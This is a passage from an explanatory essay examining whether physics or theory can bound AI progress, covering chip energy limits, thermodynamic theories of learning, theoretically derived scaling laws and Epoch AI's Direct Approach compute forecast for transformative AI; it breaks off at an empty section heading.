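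The wires are harder to improve. Smaller transistors use less energy, but shrinking a wire barely changes its capacitance per metre, which had stayed about the same for at least 15 years. Ho and colleagues allowed for at most a tenfold improvement. They also assumed the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.6 and 0.1 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but they judged that correcting the resulting errors would cancel the gain.

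They then repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges and calculated the efficiency for each draw. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The energy of a multiplication grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so this corresponds to 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The uncertainty is a factor of five for one standard deviation, which gives a range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

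At the time, an H100 sold for about $30,000 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so energy efficiency had little effect on the cost of computing. If hardware became very cheap, electricity would make up most of that cost. At the central estimate and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity buys about 10^22 16-bit operations, however little the chips cost.

Chips have improved since then. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) put the best ones at 1.4 to 2.1 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, and its *AI energy use*, updated in 2026, still gives a rate of roughly 40% a year. If the best chips have kept to that rate, they now perform about 4 × 10^12 operations per joule, and the central estimate is about 70 times higher. Developers have increased their use of computation faster than chips have become more efficient, so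 the power needed to train the largest models was still doubling every year as of 2025.

The upper bound estimated by Ho and colleagues covers only one family of designs. Their definition of CMOS excludes analogue, optical and reversible computing, and chips that calculate inside their own memory. *Training thermodynamic computers by gradient descent* (2025) describes another design, a computer that would make use of the random motion of heat, which conventional chips use energy to overcome. A small digital network that recognises handwritten digits performs 26,432 multiplications for each image, at about 10^-12 joules each. The paper estimates that the thermodynamic version would use less than a ten-millionth of that energy. Nobody had built the hardware, and a network for recognising digits is tiny by current standards, but the CMOS ceiling would not apply to the thermodynamic computer's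 efficiency.

### Forethought's estimates of the room left

Better chips are only one way to improve AI. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (March 2025), Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, tried to estimate the total room for improvement. It measured this in *effective compute*, which counts a doubling of algorithmic efficiency as a doubling of computation. Forethought calls the paper a rough research note and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

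The largest part is software, where Forethought expects room for about 12 factors of ten, or a trillionfold. It starts from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. It assumed that GPT-6, then hypothetical, would need 10^29 training operations. If each of those operations were as useful as one of the brain's, matching the brain's efficiency would save five factors of ten. Forethought then added four to ten more factors of ten, because a well-designed learner should need much less computation than the brain. People spend little of their lives in focused study, much of what they see and hear teaches them little, and the brain evolved under biological constraints. The total is 9 to 15 factors of ten, with a midpoint of 12.

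For chip technology, Forethought took the 200-fold improvement from Ho and colleagues, about two factors of ten, as the limit of current designs. To estimate what other designs might add, it used Landauer's limit. An 8-bit operation turns two 8-bit numbers into one, so it must erase at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. That permits 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, about six and a half factors of ten above the 10^13 it gives for chips of the time, and reversible computing could go further.

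The third part is the production of more chips, and Forethought bases its limit on the energy available to run them. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought supposed that this share could grow a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captured at the time. Together, these increases would allow 300,000 times as many chips, or about five orders of magnitude more. Capturing all the sun's energy would add another nine orders of magnitude.

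Software alone would therefore allow a gain of 12 orders of magnitude, software and chip technology together 18, and all three 23 on Earth or 32 with the sun's entire energy output.

Some of these numbers are much better supported than others. Astronomers know the sun's output well, so the last nine factors of ten are physically sound, however remote. The software estimate has no comparable basis. If the figure of 10^24 is right, the brain is evidence that this much computation is enough for human-level learning, which supports the first five factors of ten. The other seven are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. The argument does not rule out a larger number, as Forethought acknowledges.

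The chip estimate depends heavily on the assumption that each operation erases 10 bits. At 10,000 bits per operation, as in an H100, the room for efficiency gains before reaching Landauer's limit would shrink from about 6.5 orders of magnitude to 3.5. The table shows how this assumption affects the energy of a training run.

| Efficiency assumed | Energy for 10^27 operations |
|---|---|
| 10^12 operations per joule | 280 GWh |
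| Central CMOS estimate of Ho and colleagues, 16-bit | 1 GWh |
| Landauer's limit, 10,000 bits erased per operation | 8 MWh |
| Landauer's limit, 10 bits erased per operation | 8 kWh |

Landauer's theorem relates energy to erased bits. To work out what AI could do with a power station's output, a regulator would also need two relationships that physics does not supply: how many bits a useful operation erases, which depends on the circuit, and how much a model learns from an operation, which depends on the training method.

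### Theories that treat learning as a thermodynamic process

A few physicists and computer scientists have tried to skip the circuit and connect energy directly with what a system learns. Goldt and Seifert (2016), in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Learning*, studied a model of a neuron whose connection strengths, or weights, are physical quantities that heat constantly jostles. The neuron receives a set of patterns, and for each one the correct response is either to fire or to stay silent. A learning force pushes the weights until the neuron's responses match the correct ones. Goldt and Seifert proved that

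information learned ≤ total entropy production of the weights

The left side is the mutual information between the correct responses and the neuron's responses. The right side is the increase in the weights' entropy plus the heat they release divided by the temperature, with both terms in units of k. The efficiency of learning is the left side divided by the right, and it cannot exceed 1.

In their simplest example, the neuron has one weight and learns one of two equally likely responses, so there is one bit to learn. A spring holds the weight near zero, and the learning force pulls it to one side. If the force holds the weight three times as far from zero as heat typically moves it, the neuron learns about 0.64 bits. When the force is applied suddenly, their formula gives 4.5 kT of released heat and an efficiency of about 9%. When the force builds up gradually over 100 times the weight's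 natural response time, the heat falls to 0.09 kT and the efficiency rises to about 57%. The efficiency approaches 100% only when the force is very strong and builds up very slowly.

Goldt and Seifert also analysed a neuron with a very large number of weights that learns by strengthening connections between neurons that fire together. Its efficiency never reaches 1, even when it learns infinitely slowly, because this learning rule wastes some of the information in the patterns. *Theoretical bound of the efficiency of learning* (2022) derived an upper limit on efficiency from a stronger inequality for the entropy that one part of a system produces.

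This result concerns physical heat, measured in joules, but it covers only a very limited kind of learning. The correct responses are random and unrelated to each other, so the neuron can only memorise them. The proof also excludes learning algorithms that use feedback. The bound is an extremely loose guide to the energy that AI needs. If a model with a trillion parameters stored 3.6 bits in each, the ratio that Morris and colleagues measured in much smaller models, it would hold 3.6 × 10^12 bits. At kT ln 2 per bit, the minimum energy needed to learn them is about 10^-8 joules. The training run in the table uses 10^15 joules at 10^12 operations per joule, which is 10^23 times as much.

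### The epistemic speed limit

Okanohara (2026), in *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I*, derived a limit on how fast a system can learn. Okanohara, who works at the Japanese AI company Preferred Networks, considers all the models that a training procedure might produce from different random starts. Each model is a point in the space of possible parameter values, and training moves this whole cloud of points. The cost of training is the average squared speed of the points, added up over time, and it satisfies

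cost ≥ (distance)² / (training time)

The distance is an average (the root mean square) of how far the points would travel if the starting cloud were rearranged into the final one in the way that makes this average smallest. If a single model moves 10 units in 5 hours, the lower bound is 100/5, or 20, and it falls to 10 if the move takes 10 hours. The proof uses the fact that, for a journey of fixed length and duration, the total of squared speeds is lowest when the speed is constant.

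Okanohara calls this cost "entropy production" but distinguishes it in a footnote from the thermodynamic quantity that involves heat. The inequality would hold even for a computer that used no energy. Okanohara also says the inequality does not limit what a system can eventually learn.

The paper nevertheless suggests that anyone who expects arbitrarily explosive growth in intelligence must be assuming infinite learning time, no entropy production, or a breakdown of the theory. Okanohara presents this as a conceptual implication, not a bound on any particular system, but even that seems too strong, because the inequality does not limit entropy production and so allows any speed. Distance between parameters is also a poor measure of learning. If two neurons in a network swap places along with all their connections, many parameters change but the network's behaviour stays exactly the same.

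*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning Part II* (Okanohara, 2026; revised in September) is more careful. It presents the inequality as geometry and says that equating the cost with physical entropy production or computation requires a separate model. It also shows that distance alone does not determine whether a system can reach a goal. In its example, two goals lie equally far from the starting point, but the system can reach only one because the permitted updates move the parameters in a single direction. The revision withdraws earlier claims about when a trained model loses its ability to take on new tasks, because Akihito Sudo found counterexamples, but the inequality still stands.

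### Bits per joule

In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) proposed two measures of an AI system's energy efficiency. The first is the number of new bits of information about its environment that the system retains per joule. The second is the number of bits of control, per joule, that its actions give it over what happens next. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight distinguishable outcomes has 3 bits of control.

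They derived a ceiling for the first measure by combining two earlier results. The data-processing inequality implies that a system cannot learn more about the world than it learns about its data. An inequality like Goldt and Seifert's implies that what it learns about its data is at most its entropy production. If the system reuses its memory and its own entropy returns to its starting value each cycle, the ceiling is 1/(kT ln 2), or about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat at room temperature.

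Takahashi and Hayashi also prove that the ceiling disappears without that condition. Suppose the system is given an n-bit memory already set to zero. For each bit of some fact about the world, it flips the corresponding memory bit if the fact's bit is 1 and leaves it alone if it is 0, which produces a perfect copy. Repeating the flips would restore the zeros, so the process is reversible. If it runs slowly enough, the system can gain up to n bits while releasing arbitrarily little heat.

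Erasing the memory to make it blank took kT ln 2 of energy per bit, which the calculation left out because the erasure happened outside the system's boundary. Once the boundary includes the erasure, the upper limit applies again. Efficiency in bits per joule therefore has no meaning until someone states what the boundary contains, and Takahashi and Hayashi provide a checklist for doing so.

Takahashi and Hayashi illustrate the method with two language models of 410 million and 1 billion parameters, trained on the same text. On a standard test, the larger model needs 2.98 bits per token and the smaller one 3.44, which saves about 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training the larger model took an estimated 4.4 billion joules more, so the saving was about 0.1 bits per joule of extra energy. But the billion tokens were an arbitrary choice, and with a trillion tokens the same calculation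 would give 100 bits per joule. Comparing two systems can still be informative if both use the same conventions, but the distance from the thermodynamic limit of 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule is not informative. They attribute today's diminishing returns to algorithms and engineering, not to thermodynamic limits.

*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) surveys several rival measures. One divides useful work by the information irreversibly lost, another is a ratio of watts to intelligence, and a third estimates the resources needed to reorganise a system's existing knowledge. This variety suggests that researchers do not yet agree on what a thermodynamic theory of learning should measure.

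### Why none of these is a Carnot limit

Carnot's theorem limits the work an engine can do, which is what a mine owner pays for, and applying it requires only two thermometer readings. The theories of learning limit bits or distances between parameters, and nobody knows how to convert either quantity into the ability to do a job. Learning systems are also much further from their limits than early steam engines were. Newcomen's 1712 engine reached about 2% of its maximum efficiency, so an engineer who knew the maximum could have learned something from it. Current training is about twenty orders of magnitude from the corresponding limits, and halving the energy it uses would hardly change that distance.

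The CMOS estimate comes closest. If the best chips perform 4 × 10^12 operations per joule, they reach about 1.4% of the central estimate, not far below the share of its theoretical limit that Newcomen's engine reached. Chip designers can use the estimate to measure their distance from the limit and to see that the wires deserve as much attention as the transistors. But its range is wide and it covers only one technology. It also concerns arithmetic, so a better learning algorithm would make the limit no easier or harder to reach.

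### Two limits that cells appeared to break

In both of the earlier biological examples from Asimov Press, the calculation was correct, but one of its assumptions did not hold inside a cell.

Enzymologists had calculated the diffusion limit by working out that, even in an extremely concentrated solution, random drifting lets an enzyme meet its target molecules about 100 million to 1 billion times per second. Some gene-controlling proteins that biochemists measured in the early 1970s were faster, because a protein that can slide along DNA needs only to hit the strand near its target sequence rather than at the exact spot. By the late 1980s biochemists had a model that combined sliding with occasional hops between strands. In 2007 researchers attached a fluorescent label to one such protein, the lac repressor, and saw it behave as the model predicted.

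The other limit concerned accuracy. When a cell builds a protein, it has to select the correct building block from similar ones that bind slightly less strongly. At thermal equilibrium, the error rate depends only on the difference in binding energy, ΔE, and is roughly e^(−ΔE/kT). In 1974 John Hopfield proposed a process called *kinetic proofreading* to explain how cells make far fewer errors than this. After a building block binds, the cell uses chemical energy to drive a step that it cannot easily reverse, and the block then has a second chance to fall off. If one wrong block in 100 passes the first check and one in 100 of those passes the second, the error rate falls to one in 10,000, with no change in the binding energies.

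The equilibrium formula was a true limit for a system with no supply of energy, but cells have one. A bits-per-joule ceiling fails in much the same way when blank memory enters from outside. Even with proofreading, the highest accuracy requires a very slow process that uses a great deal of energy. Later researchers worked out how much speed and energy a cell must give up for a given error rate. Theories of learning have not yet produced a similar trade-off in units that anyone can measure in a real AI system.

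Hopfield went on to study networks of artificial neurons and calculated how many memories such a network could store. Real brains appeared to store far more than the theory allowed with the same number of neurons. Hopfield took this as a sign that the model lacked something essential, and later worked on a new design, dense associative memory, that can store many more memories.

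## Can scaling laws be derived from theory instead of fitted to data?

Scaling laws already offer a trade-off that developers can measure, between the size of a model and the amount of text it reads. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget C a developer who doubles the number of parameters N must halve the number of tokens D. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted gives the best split:

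N grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and D grows as C^(α/(α+β))

The fitted values of α and β are both close to one third, so the optimal N and D each grow roughly as the square root of C. With 100 times as much compute, the model should be ten times as large and trained on ten times as much text. This is the *compute-optimal rule*, or Chinchilla rule, and in practice it means training on about 20 tokens per parameter.

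An earlier study at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, recommended exponents of 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data. With those exponents, the same hundredfold increase in budget would call for a model 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the error to experiments on models that were too small, a parameter count that left some out, and a fixed warm-up period at the start of training. Two sets of careful measurements thus led to quite different advice. A theory that explained the rule could show when it holds and whether it will continue at budgets nobody has tried.

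### Learning as peeling

Nayak and Varshney represent training as a network with texts on one side and concepts on the other. A line joins a text to a concept if a model can learn the concept from that text. The number of concepts a model can hold is proportional to its parameter count, and the number of texts is proportional to the number of tokens. The lines are random, and the average number of concepts per text stays the same as the model grows.

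The model learns a concept when it finds a text in which that concept is the only one it doesn't yet know. Suppose it has five texts:

| Text | Concepts in it |
|---|---|
| 1 | fractions |
| 2 | fractions, percentages |
| 3 | percentages, interest |
| 4 | interest, mortgages, tax |
| 5 | mortgages, tax |

The model learns fractions from text 1. Percentages are then the only unknown concept in text 2, so it learns those next, and then it learns interest from text 3. The process stops there because texts 4 and 5 each still contain two unknown concepts. If text 5 covered only tax, the model would learn everything. Without text 1, it would learn nothing from the other four.

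Engineers use the same procedure, called *peeling*, to decode Gallager's error-correcting codes when a channel has erased some of the bits. Each check in the code requires a group of bits to contain an even number of ones. If only one bit in a group is missing, the decoder can work out its value, which may leave another group with only one bit missing. In the learning model, concepts correspond to erased bits and texts correspond to checks. Coding theorists had already calculated how often this decoding fails, even for messages of limited length, so Nayak and Varshney could apply those results to a finite training budget.

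### Why model size and data grow together

Peeling works very well above a threshold number of texts per concept and very badly below it. In their main example, Nayak and Varshney assume an average of six concepts per text. The threshold is then about 4.5 texts per concept, according to the standard calculation for large random networks. With four texts per concept, peeling stalls after the model has learned about 11% of the concepts, but with five, the model learns nearly all of them.

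The compute budget 6ND ≤ C limits the product of the number of concepts and the number of texts. A larger model has room for more concepts, but the budget then allows fewer texts for each, and if the ratio of texts to concepts falls below the threshold, the model learns very little. A model that is too small learns everything it has room for and gains nothing from the remaining texts. The best choice at any large budget is therefore close to the threshold. Since the threshold is a ratio, model size and data must grow in equal proportion.

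To prove that the optimal ratio of texts to concepts is constant, Nayak and Varshney rule out the alternatives. If the number of texts per concept shrank towards zero as budgets grew, so would the share of concepts learned. If the number grew without limit, the model would eventually learn almost everything it had room for, and the developer could do better with a slightly larger model and slightly less text.

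The proof does not determine that ratio. For their graphs, Nayak and Varshney assume 200,000 parameters per concept and 800,000 tokens per text. At 4.5 texts per concept, this gives 18 tokens per parameter, close to the measured 20. But the agreement depends on the two assumed numbers, and doubling the length of a text would double the predicted ratio. A text of 800,000 tokens is about as long as *War and Peace*, and the model is supposed to learn six concepts from it. It is unclear what these texts and concepts correspond to in a real training set.

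The sharp threshold is a more serious problem. Under the same assumptions, Chinchilla could hold 350,000 concepts and was trained on 1.75 million texts, or five per concept. If its developers had doubled the model and halved the text, using the same compute, peeling would have stalled after about 15,000 concepts. The formula of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts that this change would have raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats per token, from 1.92. Real training is far less sensitive to such changes than peeling is, but the part of the proof that limits model size relative to data depends on this collapse.

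Equal growth also depends on all concepts being about equally common. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (Wadell, Bhutani and colleagues, including Nayak and Varshney, 2025) applies the same network to models that learn from descriptions of molecules. When a few concepts are common and most are rare, the theory predicts that data must grow faster than model size. *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite, with parameters growing as C^0.69 and tokens as C^0.31. Even so, models trained on 20 tokens per parameter came within 1% of the lowest fitted loss at every budget. When the best split is only slightly better than nearby ones, it is hard to distinguish between rules by experiment, and a developer loses little by choosing the wrong one.

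Nayak and Varshney also use the share of concepts left unlearned to calculate a minimum for the excess loss, the part above the entropy of the text. Hoffmann and colleagues measured losses above this minimum, and Nayak and Varshney suggest that a tighter proof or a better architecture could close the gap. The minimum applies only to a system that learns by peeling, so it does not limit learning systems in general.

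### Sudden abilities and plateaus

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow, which researchers call *emergence*. To explain it, Nayak and Varshney add levels of skills to the network. A model acquires a skill when it has learned at least one of the skill's own concepts and the necessary skills from the level below. Two skills become linked when they appear together often enough in the training texts. The model can then combine any skills connected by a chain of links, including in combinations it has never seen.

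In a random network with an average of less than one link per skill, the skills form only small, separate clusters. Above one link, a single large cluster appears, the *giant component*, and it soon takes in most of the network. If c is the average number of links, the share γ of skills in the giant component satisfies

γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)

A model is certain to succeed at a task that needs five skills if all five are in the giant component, so its accuracy on such tasks is at least about γ^5.

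| Average links per skill | Share of skills in the giant component | Minimum accuracy on a five-skill task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 32% |
| 3 | 94% | 74% |

More training adds links gradually, but accuracy stays near zero until the giant component forms and then climbs quickly.

Most real tests mix questions of different difficulty. The separate jumps merge into a smooth rise if the difficulties are spread evenly around one level, but into a series of steps if they form clusters. Nayak and Varshney give the example of a test with 40% of its questions around level 20, 40% around level 60 and 20% around level 95. Accuracy rises to about 40% and levels off until the model is large enough to combine the skills around level 60. It then rises to about 80% and levels off again until the model is large enough to answer the hardest questions. In this theory, plateaus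 result from gaps between clusters of difficulty, so a model that has stopped improving may improve again when it grows.

A simpler explanation of emergence is the way researchers score tests. If a model's chance of getting each step right rises smoothly from 50% to 90%, its chance of getting all five steps of a problem right rises from 3% to 59%, which can look like a sudden new ability. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made this argument. Nayak and Varshney accept it but maintain that an underlying ability to combine skills still undergoes a real transition.

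The step-shaped curve would be valuable to an official who wanted warning of a dangerous ability, but using it would require knowing each skill's level, how many lower skills it requires and how often training texts combine it with others. Nobody knows how to measure these. The theory also assumes that a larger model can learn the harder skills, so the gains after each plateau follow from how the example was set up.

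### The same rule from an ideal learner

Jeon and Van Roy reached nearly the same rule without concepts or peeling. They imagine that an infinitely wide neural network with one hidden layer produces the data, and that a Bayesian learner tries to imitate it with a network of limited width n. The learner's excess loss has two parts. One comes from having seen only T examples, and the other from using a network that is too small to copy the source. Leaving out constants and some logarithms, they prove that

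excess loss ≤ (log n)/T + 1/n

The first part is inversely proportional to T and the second to n. For a fixed budget n × T, the best plan is to keep the two parts about equal. Parameters and data then each grow roughly as the square root of the budget.

Results from the 1990s by the statistician Andrew Barron had n/T in place of (log n)/T. Balancing n/T against 1/n requires T to grow as the square of n, so a compute budget 100 times as large would call for about 22 times as much data and a network only 4.6 times as large. The results differ because Barron's bound treats every new parameter as another unknown, while Jeon and Van Roy assume that a few hidden units largely determine the source's output, so a wider network adds little to what the learner must discover.

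In their earlier paper, they tested the prediction by training small networks on up to about 150,000 examples, and the results at the larger budgets were consistent with equal growth. The examples came from the same kind of artificial source as in the theory, so the experiment tested the mathematics but not whether language resembles that source. Their formula is only an upper bound on the error, so the split that minimises it is sure to be the best only if the bound is tight, which they conjecture but do not prove.

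The two theories agree despite their differences, but this is weak evidence that peeling, or an infinitely wide network, is a good description of learning from text. Equal growth follows from almost any theory in which the errors caused by small models and small datasets shrink at similar rates.

### Adding time to reason

The Chinchilla rule counts only the computation used in training. Running a model takes about 2N operations per token, so running Chinchilla would have used as much computation as training it after 4.2 trillion tokens. Reasoning models generate far more tokens per answer, so they reach such totals after fewer answers.

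*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) extends the network of skills to inference. It treats an answer as a walk through the network, called *directed stochastic skill search*. A task requires m skills in a fixed order. At each step the model has some probability of finding the next skill and applying it correctly. A failed step uses tokens but never undoes earlier progress.

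If a task requires five skills and each step has a 20% chance of success, a model needs 25 steps on average to finish. Its chance of finishing is 3% within ten steps, 58% within 25 and 98% within 50. Under the theory, average accuracy across tasks of varied difficulty rises by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in computation. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already shown this pattern on a mathematics competition. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues reproduced it using rounded values they chose as plausible.

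They also prove that increasing a model's size can help more when the model reasons for longer. Suppose a larger model doubles the chance of success at a hard step from 1% to 2%. That is a gain of one percentage point with a single attempt, but with 50 attempts the chance of succeeding at least once rises from 39% to 64%. An ability that seemed to have stopped improving with size can start improving again when the model has more time to reason.

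When the compute budget includes running the model as well as training it, the best model is smaller and trained on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because every parameter adds to the compute needed for every answer. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues cite experiments in which models continued to improve beyond 10,000 tokens per parameter, 500 times the Chinchilla ratio. Their own calculations simplify real systems. For example, they assume that the model never forgets a step and that, when it tries several lines of reasoning at once, a perfect judge picks the best.

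### Predicting the exponent from the text itself

None of these theories gives the actual rate at which a language model's loss falls. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) set out to calculate it from two properties of the text. The first is how quickly the next word becomes easier to predict with more preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), where n is the number of earlier tokens. The second is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. It falls as n^(−β), where n is the number of tokens separating them. This β is not the one in the scaling law.

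A small dataset contains random coincidences, and their strength falls as one over the square root of the number of tokens P. A model can learn to use a word n places back only if the real link is stronger than these coincidences. The distance over which it can make use of context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)). Combining this with the first property gives

excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written children's stories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88. These values predict an exponent of 0.185, which means that training on ten times as much text lets a model use 3.7 times as much preceding text and cuts its excess loss by about 35%. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the losses of small transformers that the team trained on these texts, without any fitting of the exponents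 to the loss curves.

The test is not fully independent, because the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained models instead of by counting words. Different kinds of model did give nearly the same value. For Wikipedia, the team also estimated β from only the first part of the curve, because the links between words fade at a different rate beyond about 32 tokens.

Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that their formula may point to a fundamental limit on what language models can achieve with a given amount of data, though they also give a reason for doubt. On simple artificial languages, transformers follow the theory, but convolutional networks, an older design first used for images, can do better because they reuse the same pattern detector at every position. An untried architecture might also do better than the formula predicts on real text.

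*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) trained models to predict random walks, in which a point hops between the nodes of a network. The losses followed power laws nearly as closely as they do for natural language, and sometimes more closely. Such walks need not contain the power-law statistics that Cagnetta's group measured in text, so smooth scaling curves may arise for more than one reason. If they do, a theory can match the curve for language without identifying its cause.

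### What a perfect balance leaves untouched

Nayak and Varshney remark that their proof may mean "there are no gains from better scaling of data and compute remaining". This applies only to how a budget is divided between model size and text. Their proof holds the learning procedure and the texts fixed and allows the model one pass through the data. They leave improvements in architecture and data quality to future work, and both would change the network. For example, if each text contained an average of three concepts instead of six, the peeling threshold would fall from about 4.5 texts per concept to about one. The model would then learn far more from the same budget, and the rule of equal growth would still hold.

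Better balance has historically been a small part of progress. Researchers measure such gains by how much less training compute a new method needs to match an old one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also looks at how much more capable a model becomes with the same amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the compute savings from methods introduced between 2012 and 2023, at the training scale typical of 2023. The last two rows of the table come from other studies they cite.

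| Change | Estimated saving in training compute |
|---|---|
| From Kaplan's split of the budget to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 times |
| From LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers | 352 times |
| Smaller changes to networks and training | 2.6 times |
| Better selection of data | 3 to 10 times, very uncertain |
| Training models to reason | About 10 times, but with a higher cost per answer |

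The factors in the first three rows multiply to about 3,400, and rebalancing accounts for 16% of that on a logarithmic scale. An earlier statistical study led by Anson Ho estimated the total at 22,000. Gundlach's group had to extrapolate from models with at most 29 million parameters, so the figure for transformers is uncertain. They also found that the advantage of transformers grows with scale. On very small training runs, all the innovations they tested together improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten.

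Neither the graph theory nor these estimates cover reinforcement learning, except for its contribution to the figure for reasoning. The graph theory starts with a fixed collection of texts, so a proof about the best use of those texts cannot set a limit on what a model learns from feedback.

### Has any of these theories predicted something new?

People were already discussing the Chinchilla rule, emergence and plateaus when the 2024 paper explained them. Its only prediction is that ability can jump again after a plateau as models grow. Language models have become far more capable since then, but developers have also changed their data, architectures and training methods, so the gains can't be credited to size alone. No one has yet chosen a test, worked out its clusters of difficulty in advance and predicted where the next jump would come.

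The theory made one wrong prediction. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues report that the original formula for combining skills sometimes implied that a model would become more accurate if its developers moved away from the Chinchilla ratio, when real models get worse. They rewrote the formula so that a skill depends on how many of its concepts the model has learned, instead of how often skills appear together in the training texts. They say the main conclusions of the 2024 paper still hold. They also acknowledge that their formula for learning concepts shows a sharp drop when a model is too large for its data, and they exclude such models from the theory.

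Cagnetta and colleagues have come closest to a real forecast, because they calculated their exponents from measurements of the text, and the training runs could have proved them wrong. But they published the predictions and results in the same paper, and their models could use only a few tens of tokens of context. Today's largest models accept more than 100,000 tokens and train on trillions, and the team does not know whether the formula still works at that scale.

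## Can a scaling law bound the compute that human-level AI would need?

A scaling law predicts a model's loss, but officials want to know what a model with that loss can do. Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed a way to infer this from the loss, which their organisation, Epoch AI, calls the *Direct Approach*. They assume that if an expert cannot tell a model's work from a human expert's, the model must be at least as competent as the human. The compute needed to train such a model is then enough for human-level performance, though less might be enough.

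Barnett and Besiroglu give chess as an example. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell a program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end well before that, so one game usually isn't enough to tell them apart, and the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For language, the equivalent is the number of tokens a judge must read to tell a model's text from a person's, which they call the model's *k-performance*.

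### How many tokens a judge needs

The judge reads a text one token at a time, knowing that a human expert and a model are equally likely to have written it. An ideal judge also knows the exact probability that each of them would give to every token. If the model would use the next token 4% of the time and the human would use it 2% of the time, the odds that the model wrote the text double. On a logarithmic scale, that adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of evidence for the model. Other tokens favour the human, so the total rises and falls as the judge reads.

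The judge stops at 90% confidence either way, when the odds reach 9 to 1 and the total is ln 9, or 2.20 nats, from zero. A judge who stops at exactly 90% confidence is right nine times out of ten. The average evidence for the true author at that point is therefore

0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76 nats

For human text, the average evidence per token is the KL divergence, or the model's excess loss. By a result that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, the average total is the average number of tokens multiplied by the average evidence per token. So

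tokens needed = 1.76 / excess loss

No judge can do better on average at the same level of accuracy. Real judges do worse, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply the result by a *slowdown factor*. A judge with a slowdown of 50 moves only a fiftieth as far as the ideal judge after each token, or equivalently notices only one piece of evidence in 50.

The published Chinchilla formula, with its exponents rounded to two decimal places, gives the Chinchilla model an excess loss of about 0.25 nats per token (the unrounded exponents give the 0.23 quoted earlier). At that loss, an ideal judge would recognise the model's writing after about 7 tokens, and a judge 50 times slower would need about 360 tokens, or roughly 270 words.

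Halving the excess loss doubles the number of tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, this doubling requires about 90 times as much compute, and a tenfold increase requires about three million times as much.

### From tokens to a forecast

Barnett and Besiroglu estimated the compute needed for *transformative AI*, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They had no measurements of the slowdown or the required length, so they averaged the guesses of Epoch staff. They put a 70% probability on a slowdown between about 10 and 290, with a median of about 53, and the same probability on a required length between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens, with a median of about 21,000. Epoch AI based the lengths on scientific papers, which it says average 5,600 tokens, because a system able to do science would probably be transformative.

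At the two medians, the model's excess loss must fall to about 0.0044 nats per token, which takes about 10^35 operations. The table shows the results for other choices under the same formula.

| Tokens the model must survive | Ideal judge | Judge 10 times slower | Judge 53 times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,600 | 10^43 operations | 10^36 | 10^31 |
| 21,000 | 10^46 | 10^40 | 10^35 |
| 142,000 | 10^52 | 10^45 | 10^40 |

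If the two inputs vary independently over the ranges the staff gave, the middle 80% of the distribution spans about 10^26 to 10^44 operations. About 7% of the probability lies below 10^25, roughly the size of the largest training run at the time. No such run had produced transformative AI, so Barnett and Besiroglu moved some of the probability to higher values.

Epoch's interactive model turns this distribution into dates. It starts with a 2023 training run that cost $61 million, at about 4 × 10^17 operations per dollar. Spending then grows, and chips and algorithms improve, at rates based mostly on past trends, with a limit on each. The limit on spending is most likely between 0.014% and 1.5% of the world's annual output. The model draws a value for every uncertain quantity, finds the first year in which effective compute exceeds the requirement, and repeats this many times.

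The resulting median date for transformative AI was 2029, with a 10% chance by 2025, 57% by 2030, 85% by 2050 and 91% by 2100. Epoch warned that these figures were not its authors' overall views. Besiroglu, for one, expected a much later date. The description of a 2025 podcast, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, gives his estimate as 2045 or later.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies how AI might develop, tested how much the forecast depended on the guesses. The version it used gave a median date of 2033. Assuming that human judges are only two to five times slower than an ideal one moved the median to 2076, and raising the required length tenfold moved it to 2057. In a separate version of the model, the corrected Chinchilla fit lowered the median requirement from 10^36 operations to 10^34 and moved the median date from 2054 to 2044.

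### Why the bound is soft

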